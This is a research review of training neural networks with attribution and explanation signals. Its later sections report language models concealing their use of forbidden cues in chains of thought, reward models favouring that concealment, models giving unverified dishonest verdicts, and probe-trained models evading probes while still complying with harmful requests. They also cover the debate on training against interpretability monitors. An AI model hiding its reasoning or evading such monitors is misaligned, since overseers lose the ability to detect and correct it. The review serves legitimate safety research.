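Dembinsky and colleagues made all four measurements on the same networks. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to classify the clothing into ten classes. Each dataset had one shortcut: a coloured square in the top left corner, the kind of photograph in the background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, compared with 10% by chance. The networks were ResNet18, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

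The four training objectives come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a study of networks that answer questions about images. All four use the object's mask, but only two use attributions.

| Objective | What it adds to training | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The correct label for an image with only the object on a plain background | Altered input |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for every class when the object is covered | Altered input |
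| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the object | Explanation loss |
| Alignment | A penalty on differences between the attribution map and the mask | Explanation loss |

Both explanation losses used the absolute input gradient, rescaled so that each map had the same total. A network therefore could not reduce these losses by shrinking all its gradients equally.

The researchers tried five weights for each objective, with five training runs per weight, and kept the weight with the highest accuracy on the scrambled test set. This favours the guided networks, because it compares the best of five guided settings with a single unguided one and uses the same images to choose the setting and to score it.

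Even so, the explanation losses raised accuracy on scrambled images by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, while Sufficiency raised it by up to 4.8. The explanation losses improved plausibility more than Sufficiency did, increasing the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. Uncertainty was the least reliable way to improve accuracy. No objective helped noticeably when the training data contained no shortcut, and gains were clearest where the shortcut was strongest. The vision transformer followed the same pattern, with less room for improvement.

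Accuracy on the isolated parts supports the same conclusion. Unguided ResNets did better on images of the coloured square alone than on images of the clothing alone, even when the square matched the label only half the time. Sufficiency shifted this balance towards the clothing most reliably. Part of that shift may come from familiarity, since Sufficiency trains on clothing against a plain background and the test images look the same. The scrambled test set avoids this problem because its images are complete, so its 4.8 points are better evidence.

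The maps also suggest that the explanation losses changed the network's gradients more than what it relied on. Dembinsky and colleagues computed maps with six attribution methods. The maps from the three gradient-based methods shifted clearly onto the clothing. The other three methods, which hide parts of the image and rerun the network, showed a smaller and less consistent shift. If the network had fully transferred its reliance to the clothing, both groups of maps should have shifted similarly.

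Combining all four objectives helped on some datasets with the coloured square, but the benefits did not add up, and accuracy often fell on images where the shortcut still worked. Some of that loss is expected from any network that ignores a useful shortcut. The researchers reused the weights they had chosen for each objective separately, so better tuning might improve the combination.

### The colour cast

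Sufficiency worked best when the mask could remove the shortcut from the image. A colour cast tints the clothing as well as the background, so an image of the clothing alone still contains the shortcut. With the colour cast, sufficiency produced smaller and less regular gains. The explanation losses came closer to matching it, though their gains stayed small.

A network could satisfy both explanation losses by moving all its attribution onto a coat, and still use only the coat's tint. Rieger and colleagues' penalty on single pixels had partly avoided this problem on coloured digits.

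### Better behaviour with lower faithfulness scores

For faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and then again in the opposite order. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still predicts the original class after $i$ steps of removing the highest scores first, and 0 if it does not. Let $L_i$ be the same for removing the lowest first. The score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3,$$

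which gives the early steps most of the weight.

When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, Sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy on scrambled images and increased its preference for the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. When a coloured square matched the label in 95% of training images, the combined objective also made the network more accurate on scrambled images. The network did better on clothing alone and worse on the square alone, and its maps were more concentrated on the clothing, but they scored lower for faithfulness than the unguided network's maps.

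Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour. The guided network still responded somewhat to the square, but its maps no longer showed this. The unguided network's maps had scored well because they correctly highlighted the square it relied on.

The score can also fall when training replaces a small shortcut with a larger object, even if the maps stay perfectly faithful, because it rewards concentrated evidence. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. Suppose two networks have perfectly faithful maps, and each keeps its prediction until the last step when the lowest-scoring parts of the image are removed first. When the highest-scoring parts are removed first, a network that relies on a small square loses its prediction at the first step and gets 1.55. A network that relies on a whole coat might lose it at the second step and get 0.55.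 The score is therefore hard to use for comparing the faithfulness of maps from networks that rely on different evidence.

### Brain scans

Akter and colleagues examined an explanation loss that uses no masks. The loss flips or crops the Grad-CAM map of a scan and compares the result with the map of the flipped or cropped scan. Training makes these two maps more similar to each other than to the maps of other scans. They used 3,064 scans of three types of brain tumour from 233 patients.

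| Measure | Unguided | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point of the map inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps located tumours better on both measures, but the three faithfulness tests each produced a different result. The results also conflicted within a single tumour type, glioma, where the insertion score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 but the score for removing whole regions fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

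None of these results establishes that the network came to rely more on the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier identified tumour types in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows. Testing the networks on scans with the tumour painted over would have been more informative than any of the scores in the table.

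The study is also small, with one dataset, one architecture (ResNet-50), one attribution method and one random seed. The researchers repeated the comparison on five divisions of the patients, but this doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also didn't measure how consistent the maps became, although the loss trained for consistency. The study shows that better localisation need not bring better faithfulness scores, but it can't establish how often one improves without the other.

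### Earlier doubts from chest X-rays

Researchers knew about the separation between maps and behaviour well before these studies. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) set out to confirm that correcting a network's maps would help it generalise. Correcting the maps did help on artificial images of crosses with a misleading box in one corner, and networks with better maps were also more accurate.

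They then built two X-ray tasks. The first was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two hospital collections. The second was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same side, either front or back. The test sets reversed these patterns. The table gives AUC and the overlap between the highest input gradients and the mask, averaged over ten training runs.

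| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Images with shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matched representations | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the mask. The next method trains only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The last trains on complete images but keeps the network's internal representation of each image close to that of its shuffled version.

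For the heart task, the model with the highest AUC showed no improvement in overlap. For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. The two methods with higher AUCs had less overlap than the unguided network. Across all runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between AUC and overlap, and they came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation.

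Their evidence is also limited. The training sets were small and the reversals were extreme. The circular masks for the heart task removed only the edges of the film, but clues that identify the hospital may lie anywhere on it. Altered inputs could also do harm when there was no shortcut to remove. With shuffled surroundings, the AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.76 to 0.50.

An attribution map can track a network's reliance quite well as long as the network isn't trained on the map. *Attention IoU* (2025) describes unguided networks that learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As the share of birds on a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21, and a score for how well the Grad-CAM map matched the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Viviano and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to distrust a map that improved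 because training targeted it, but not to discard maps of unguided networks.

### Same images, same labels, different boxes

The clearest evidence that an explanation loss can change a model's behaviour comes from Rao and colleagues, who guided networks with bounding boxes. In the training images of one of their datasets, Waterbirds-100, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. The labels therefore don't determine whether a network learns to classify the bird or the background.

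Rao and colleagues trained some networks to place their attribution inside the box around the bird and others to place it outside, using boxes for only 1% of the training images. They then tested the networks on waterbirds photographed on land. Unguided networks classified 43.4% of these images as waterbirds, and networks guided towards the bird classified 56.1% as waterbirds. Networks guided towards the background classified 62.8% as land, leaving only 37.2% classified as waterbirds. The two guided groups differed only in which side of the box the loss favoured, so the guidance must have caused the 19-point difference in their predictions.

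Networks guided towards the bird still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land. These were also B-cos networks, whose outputs break down exactly into contributions from each pixel. Because this makes their explanations faithful by design, the attribution map is less likely to change without the model's behaviour changing too. The result may therefore not carry over to Grad-CAM or input gradients in ordinary networks.

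Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between accuracy and localisation on everyday photographs without a planted shortcut. Background is often useful when the test images resemble the training images, so discouraging its use makes the task harder. Some guided networks still improved on both measures, and one gained 7.2 points in localisation and 1.4 in classification.

Ying and colleagues found larger benefits in answering questions about images. They changed how often each answer appeared with each type of question, so that a network could not rely on guessing the usual answer. On images of simple geometric objects, the unguided network got 36.8% of questions right. Alignment alone added 4.8 points, more than Sufficiency's 4.1, and all four objectives together added 7.0. With random masks, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the gain depended on the human information in the masks. A stronger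 network gained only 1.1 points from all four objectives.

They also looked at individual answers. When an explanation was highly faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time if the explanation closely matched the human mask, but only about one time in eight if the match was very poor. When an explanation was unfaithful, how well it matched the mask was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. These are correlations, but they fit Ross's argument that constraining explanations can improve a model's behaviour if the explanations are faithful.

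*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) also reports a favourable result. Its loss penalises the background's contribution to the prediction, measured using a version of class activation mapping closely connected to the output. This made convolutional networks more robust to changes in the background.

### Explanation losses against altered inputs

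Masks can be used in training either in an explanation loss or to edit images, so a fair comparison of the two methods has to use the same masks for both. Heo and colleagues made this comparison on photographs of six ImageNet classes. They measured the network's reliance on the relevant and irrelevant parts of each image by adding noise to those parts. A higher sensitivity score means the network responded more to noise in the relevant part.

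| Training method | Accuracy | Relative sensitivity to the relevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| Search for the worst change to irrelevant pixels | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 94.6% | 65.0 |

The gradient penalty did shift the model's reliance, but training on altered images shifted it further and reduced accuracy less. Adding the penalty to training on altered images improved both reliance and accuracy, so the explanation loss contributed something that the altered images did not.

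Their results on skin photographs do not establish that the gradient penalty reduced the network's reliance on the coloured patch. Accuracy on benign images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, as expected if the network relied less on the patch, but accuracy on malignant images fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A network that answered "benign" more often would produce the same pattern.

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to attributions. Its method searches for the image regions that best support a prediction and penalises those outside the mask. It was compared with two controls that used the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds. Across three networks and two datasets, the attribution method averaged 68.6% accuracy, against 67.6% and 67.4% for the controls. It was the most accurate in three of the six comparisons, and a control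 was the most accurate in the other three. All the test images were ordinary, so the study measures whether guidance improves accuracy, not whether it removes a shortcut.

The attribution method in that study also alters the input. It scores a region by hiding the rest of the image and running the network on what remains. Penalising a high score for a patch of background therefore trains the network to be less confident when given only that patch, much as the Uncertainty objective does. An explanation loss built this way acts on the network's outputs for altered images, whereas a loss on the input gradient acts only on the slope of the output at the original image.

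*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses altered inputs, paired to teach a network which changes should not affect its answer. On Waterbirds-100, it reports 86.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier guidance method it tested. The pairs give the network the missing combination of bird and background, or something close to it, while a box only shows where the bird is. Someone has to know the shortcut well enough to produce the pairs.

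### Why the record is mixed

Poor masks explain some failures, but they affect some losses more than others. Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50% during training. A loss that only required attribution to fall somewhere inside the box was almost unaffected, while one that required the map to fill the box performed steadily worse. Neither loss can help with a shortcut inside the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts may be why their networks still attributed importance to regions outside the mask, since a filter learned from pixels inside it can respond to similar patterns elsewhere.

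The features being scored also matter. Alignment helped much more in Ying and colleagues' study than in Dembinsky and colleagues', although both used input gradients. Ying and colleagues first used a separate detector to divide each image into objects, and their mask marked whole objects as relevant or irrelevant. In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, the gradient scored thousands of individual pixels. Pixel gradients are noisy and describe only the effect of tiny changes, so they are probably a weaker training signal. However, the two tasks also differ in other ways, and neither study isolates the effect of the features used.

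Sometimes an attribution map improves because of how software computes it. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small gate to select features inside the object's box before classification, without including Grad-CAM in the loss. In the Swin-T transformer, the score for how well Grad-CAM located birds rose from 0.280 to 0.896. When they recomputed the maps of the same trained network while treating the gate's values as constants, the score fell to 0.256. The predictions were identical in both cases, so the higher-scoring maps had largely been displaying the gate.

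In a ResNet-50, the gain held up under this check: the score rose from 0.584 to 0.715 with the gate's gradient and to 0.712 without it. But the network's behaviour changed much less than its map. With a heavily blurred and noisy background, accuracy was 72.0% for the guided network and 71.1% for the unguided one. When the bird was blurred instead, accuracy was 2.1% for the guided network and 4.8% for the unguided one. Liang and colleagues also constructed a case in which better-placed maps did not protect a network against a background shortcut.

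Setting the weight of the explanation loss may be the hardest practical problem. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training without a second loss to preserve the predictions produced maps that closely resembled the masks but severely reduced accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one earlier loss on gradient-based maps raised the share of cases in which a vision transformer's attributions landed on the object from 87% to 91%, but reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 70.1%. Dembinsky and colleagues found that even small weights shifted the maps, and that larger ones added little. A developer who watches the maps will therefore see success early, regardless of how the model's behaviour has changed.

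Accuracy on ordinary held-out images is also a poor guide for choosing the weight when those images contain the same shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the weight on images with a scrambled shortcut. Few developers have such images, and those who do could train on them directly. Ying and colleagues chose their settings on data with the same bias as the training set and still improved accuracy under the shift, so developers can sometimes choose a weight without scrambled images, though they still need them to test whether it worked.

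## Explanation signals in the training of language models

An explanation loss for a sentiment classifier might use film reviews in which a person has marked "tedious" and "badly acted" but not the director's name. A language model that writes its answers can also explain them in words, and a second model can score those explanations, which provides training signals that image classifiers lack.

### Marked words

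*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* tests whether an explanation loss makes a classifier rely more on the marked words. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, on 6,920 sentences from film reviews, and tested it on full-length reviews of films, products and businesses. They tried three attributions as the training signal:

- Last-layer attention is the weight that the final layer gives each position when it assembles the summary used for classification.
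- Attention rollout combines all $L$ layers. If $A^l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, the scores come from the product $\tilde A^L \cdots \tilde A^1$, where $\tilde A^l = \tfrac12(A^l + I)$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the information that each position carries forward unchanged.
- Gradient times input also depends on every layer.

They then explained the trained classifiers with methods not used in training, such as DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. The table gives averages over 15 runs. Plausibility is the AUC for separating marked from unmarked words, times 100, so guessing scores 50. F1 is an accuracy score that gives both classes equal weight. The "weighted sum" is the usual objective, and "constrained" training minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the network can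 reach.

| Training signal | Plausibility of that signal, unguided → guided | Plausibility of DecompX | F1, film reviews | F1, business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Last-layer attention, weighted sum | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradient times input, weighted sum | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
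| Last-layer attention, constrained | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, constrained | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Gradient times input, constrained | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Training on last-layer attention made that attention match the marks but left DecompX attributions almost unchanged. Only the last layer's attributions changed. By the last layer, each position already holds information from the rest of the sentence, so a model that attends strongly to the position of "tedious" can still use information about the director's name. Grad-CAM has the same weakness when earlier layers carry information about a hospital tag into a feature-map cell over the lungs.

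The signals that cover the whole network were much harder to satisfy. They hardly changed under the weighted sum, partly because the researchers chose their settings by classification loss. They did change under the constraint, as did the DecompX scores, but F1 fell on every set of new reviews. The small gains from the weighted sum must therefore come from something other than greater reliance on the marked words. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly.

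This evidence comes from one model and one task, and reliance is inferred from other attributions instead of tested by deleting words and rerunning the guided classifiers. DecompX did well in removal tests on the unguided classifier, which supports using it here. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small text classifiers with a similar loss on integrated gradients, which at least removes the shortcut through the last layer.

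### Explanations that the model writes

Generative models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text need not match the computation that produced the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied how preference training affects chains of thought. This training pushes a model towards responses that score highly with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

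One study gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks. In the first, the prompt contained an algebra problem, a "math book" with its solution, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the second, the model had to fill in "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone's profession without relying on stereotypes. The study measured how much the model relied on the solution or the profession by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and running the model again.

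Even before preference training, the model used the forbidden solution. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the solution in the prompt, but it admitted using the solution only 1.6 points more often. Reward models made this worse because they penalised correct answers in which the model admitted looking at the solution and rewarded those in which it didn't. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of that gain was legitimate, since the accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution narrowed slightly.

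The remedy was to give the reward model information about what the response had relied on. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the answer to the original prompt and $\hat y(x')$ the answer without the forbidden cue. If $\hat y(x) \neq \hat y(x')$, the method appended a sentence to the response admitting that it had used the cue, and the reward model scored the longer text. A stricter version appended the sentence only when the cue suggested $\hat y(x)$ and not $\hat y(x')$. This is a causal attribution for a single feature, and because it does not use a gradient, training cannot affect it by flattening one.

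The table gives the percentage of responses with an unfaithful explanation. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer followed the cue and changed when the cue was removed, but the explanation did not mention the cue's influence. Each cell gives the result for the single most likely response, then for the majority of 16 sampled responses.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.8 / 27.2 | 13.7 / 14.1 |
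| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7 / 34.0 | 13.2 / 9.8 |
| … told when the answer changed | 24.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 2.4 |
| … told only when the answer followed the cue | 22.8 / 31.6 | 7.4 / 3.9 |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2 / 33.9 | 20.8 / 25.0 |
| … told when the answer changed | 28.3 / 35.2 | 10.7 / 7.5 |
| … told only when the answer followed the cue | 23.6 / 32.5 | 12.3 / 11.7 |

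Ordinary preference training increased the rate of unfaithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons. Adding the explanation signal greatly reduced the rate for pronouns, from 25.0% to 7.5% in one case. For algebra, it reduced the rate by at most a few percentage points, and some of these reductions were within the variation between the three runs. With 16 samples, the algebra rate stayed above its level before training.

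Ferreira and colleagues appended the admission even when the model's own explanation already contained one, so the signal discouraged using the cue at least as much as concealing it. The method also requires knowing the cue in advance and being able to remove it cleanly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) nonetheless recommends this general direction, arguing that a reward model that is given only text may improve how reasoning looks without improving the reasoning.

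### Credit for individual tokens

Several methods from 2026 use attribution to decide which parts of a response to reward. Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole response one score, so a wrong step in a long calculation receives the same reward as the correct steps.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in a reward model's score $R$ when a meaningless token takes its place. Measuring this directly takes one run of the reward model per token. They estimate it from a gradient instead, as

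$$(e_t - e_0)\cdot\nabla_{e_t} R,$$

where $e_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ and $e_0$ represents the meaningless one. This is gradient times input measured from a baseline. Compared with a single reward for the final answer, it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 11.5% on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and a vision-language model of similar size by 4.9% on MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about images. *Grad2Reward* (2026) computes similar scores from the gradient of a judge model's verdict and uses them to split the reward among the tokens.

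In both methods, the attribution explains the judge rather than the model being trained. Better accuracy is evidence that the scores assign credit usefully, but it doesn't show what the trained model relies on. The scores also share the weaknesses of gradients. For example, if the judge's output has saturated, a decisive token gets almost no credit.

Other methods use attributions to choose tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) multiplies the training weight of the top-scoring 40% of response tokens by 1.5 when training Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests something similar for preference training but does not test it. *TAME* (2026) looks for the tokens in harmful training data that make a model misbehave more widely, then trains a fresh Llama-3.2-1B without a loss on those tokens. Its baseline removes the loss on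 the same number of randomly chosen tokens. This comparison is uneven because high-scoring tokens tend to have a high loss, so dropping them removes more of the training signal.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) comes closest to an explanation loss. It rewards correct responses in which the tokens that depend on an image attend to it more strongly than other tokens do. Given the results on last-layer attention in text classifiers, a test with the image altered should come before any conclusion that such a reward increases reliance on the image.

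### The objection to training on internals

Attributions are a small part of a wider dispute about whether developers should train on any signal read from inside a model. Most experiments in this dispute use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property such as dishonesty from a network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. A linear probe computes $z = w\cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$. A high score means that $h$ contains information about the property, while an attribution is supposed to measure how much the output depends on that information.

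The objection to training on interpretability tools rests on argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for fewer bad thoughts and partly for bad thoughts the detector misses. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because it also weakens the developer's ability to notice the failure. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still inspect the model's internals afterwards.

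Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give an example in *Honesty Is a Race* of how that independent look can be useful. They rewarded small language models for verdicts that no checker had verified, and some of the models began to give such verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong. On one set of logic problems, a linear probe fitted before this training could still recover the right answer from the activations of models whose honesty had collapsed.

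Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that we can learn only by experiment whether internals are a worse proxy than behaviour. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test. A critic answered in the comments that developers will use any method that seems to work unless someone has already demonstrated the damage, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm. That seems a fair worry about how companies behave, but it is also a reason to run the experiments.

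### Whether gradients pass through the probe

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ writes a response $y$, and a probe on its activations gives the response a reward $R_\theta(y)$. The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

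The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The last term changes the activations behind a given response so that the probe scores the same text higher. Differentiating through the probe uses this term, while ordinary reinforcement learning omits it. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, $R$ doesn't depend on $\theta$ and the last term is zero.

Steven Byrnes makes a related argument from the human brain, although he accepts the objection for language models trained in the obvious way. People feel distress when they learn that a faraway friend is suffering, so a belief can trigger the brain's reward signal. On his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, correcting beliefs through prediction errors and shaping desires through rewards. The reward depends on the beliefs but doesn't directly rewrite them, so it creates no gradient that would make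 them harder to read. Byrnes admits that rewards could still lead to undetected deception indirectly. If a deceptive plan that the detector misses turns up by chance, the reward will make it more common, as the first term of the formula also does. His argument is about architecture and isn't backed by experiments, and he regards the brain's separation of beliefs and desires as a large difference from language models.

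In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to reduce the number of false claims made by Gemma-3-12B. They trained probes to detect such claims and to judge whether a retraction or correction had dealt with them. They then trained the model to retract and correct its claims, using rewards from probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

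The full system made 58% fewer false claims, but most of the reduction depended on running the probes alongside the model. Of the 58 points, 35 came from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, 13 from the claims that the corrections resolved, and 10 from the trained model itself. The reward probes picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, so training had not taught the model to evade them. Prasad and colleagues caution that further training might do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

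Wehner and Fritz (2025) had earlier tried both routes on the much smaller Gemma-3-1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They first used a probe only to choose the best and worst of five sampled responses for preference training. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and a freshly trained probe still detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.93. When an ordinary text classifier chose the responses, toxic responses fell to 11%, but a fresh probe's AUC was only 0.77. Training on outputs alone can therefore also make a model's internals harder to probe.

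Wehner and Fritz then let gradients pass through the probe while the model trained on toxic comments. The model gave toxic responses 35% of the time instead of 38%. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while newly trained probes did about as well as before. They ran each experiment once, and the experiments used different training tasks, so the comparison suggests that the gradient path may matter but cannot isolate its effect.

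### Fixed and updated probes

Nanda guessed that regularly retraining a probe would make it a better training signal but would also produce representations that no simple probe can read. If the probe stayed fixed during training, a developer could probably fit a new one afterward.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with gradients passing through the probes. With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, while the average harmfulness of responses to dangerous requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but the models still complied. This is the closest parallel in the probe experiments to a text classifier whose last-layer attention matches the marks.

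Updating the probes after every training step did help, as Nanda expected. On prompts that press a model to contradict its own stated beliefs, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. The damage Nanda feared did not appear, as freshly fitted linear probes still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

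It might still appear under longer training, as one reply under Nanda's post predicts. The experiment does not settle whether it would. The detection scores also come from labelled examples in the datasets used to train the probes, so they are better evidence that the model still represents dishonesty in text it reads than that a probe would catch the model's own remaining lies.

As a side effect of the harmfulness training, the models almost never refused, and many of their responses were garbled. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe loss specifies where the activations should lie but not what a good answer would be. Responses stayed coherent under the honesty training.

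### Whether an honest solution is easier

Gradient descent tends to find whichever solution is easiest to reach. Nanda argues that a training signal has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well on the task. If an honest solution does nearly as well, evading the signal only has to be harder than finding the honest solution.

The attribution experiments fit this principle, although nobody designed them to test it. The causal signal worked in the pronoun task, where a model can ignore the profession without losing accuracy, but barely worked on algebra problems, where ignoring the solution leads to fewer correct answers. In the text classifiers, changing the last layer's attention was easier than relying only on the marked words, so training changed the attention instead.

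Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, builds a whole research programme on not fighting gradient descent. It proposes to attribute each training update to features inside the model before deciding what the model should learn from it. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into directions, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$, $d_j$ the direction of feature $j$ and $a_{j,t}$ its activation, the score over $T$ tokens is

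$$s_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t}\; d_j\cdot g_t .$$

When a text solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang, features for mathematics and for talking like a pirate both score high. A developer might want the model to learn only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to express the same thing in another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms allow developers to make this choice, but gives no figures. For now, the evidence for the programme is therefore mainly the probe experiment on false claims.

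Critics replied that the pressure would move to the parts of the update that nobody has labelled or understands. Some also feared that Goodfire would sell the method to the leading AI developers, who would then lose an independent check on their models. Nanda thought this unlikely in the near future, because the method would be awkward to fit into the developers' training systems and Goodfire had other plans.

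Goodfire's own answer is to use separate tools for training and testing. Training would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while testing would use slower, more thorough ones, including models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire concedes that this separation has a limit, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, and a model that learned to violate that assumption could evade detection by several of them at once.
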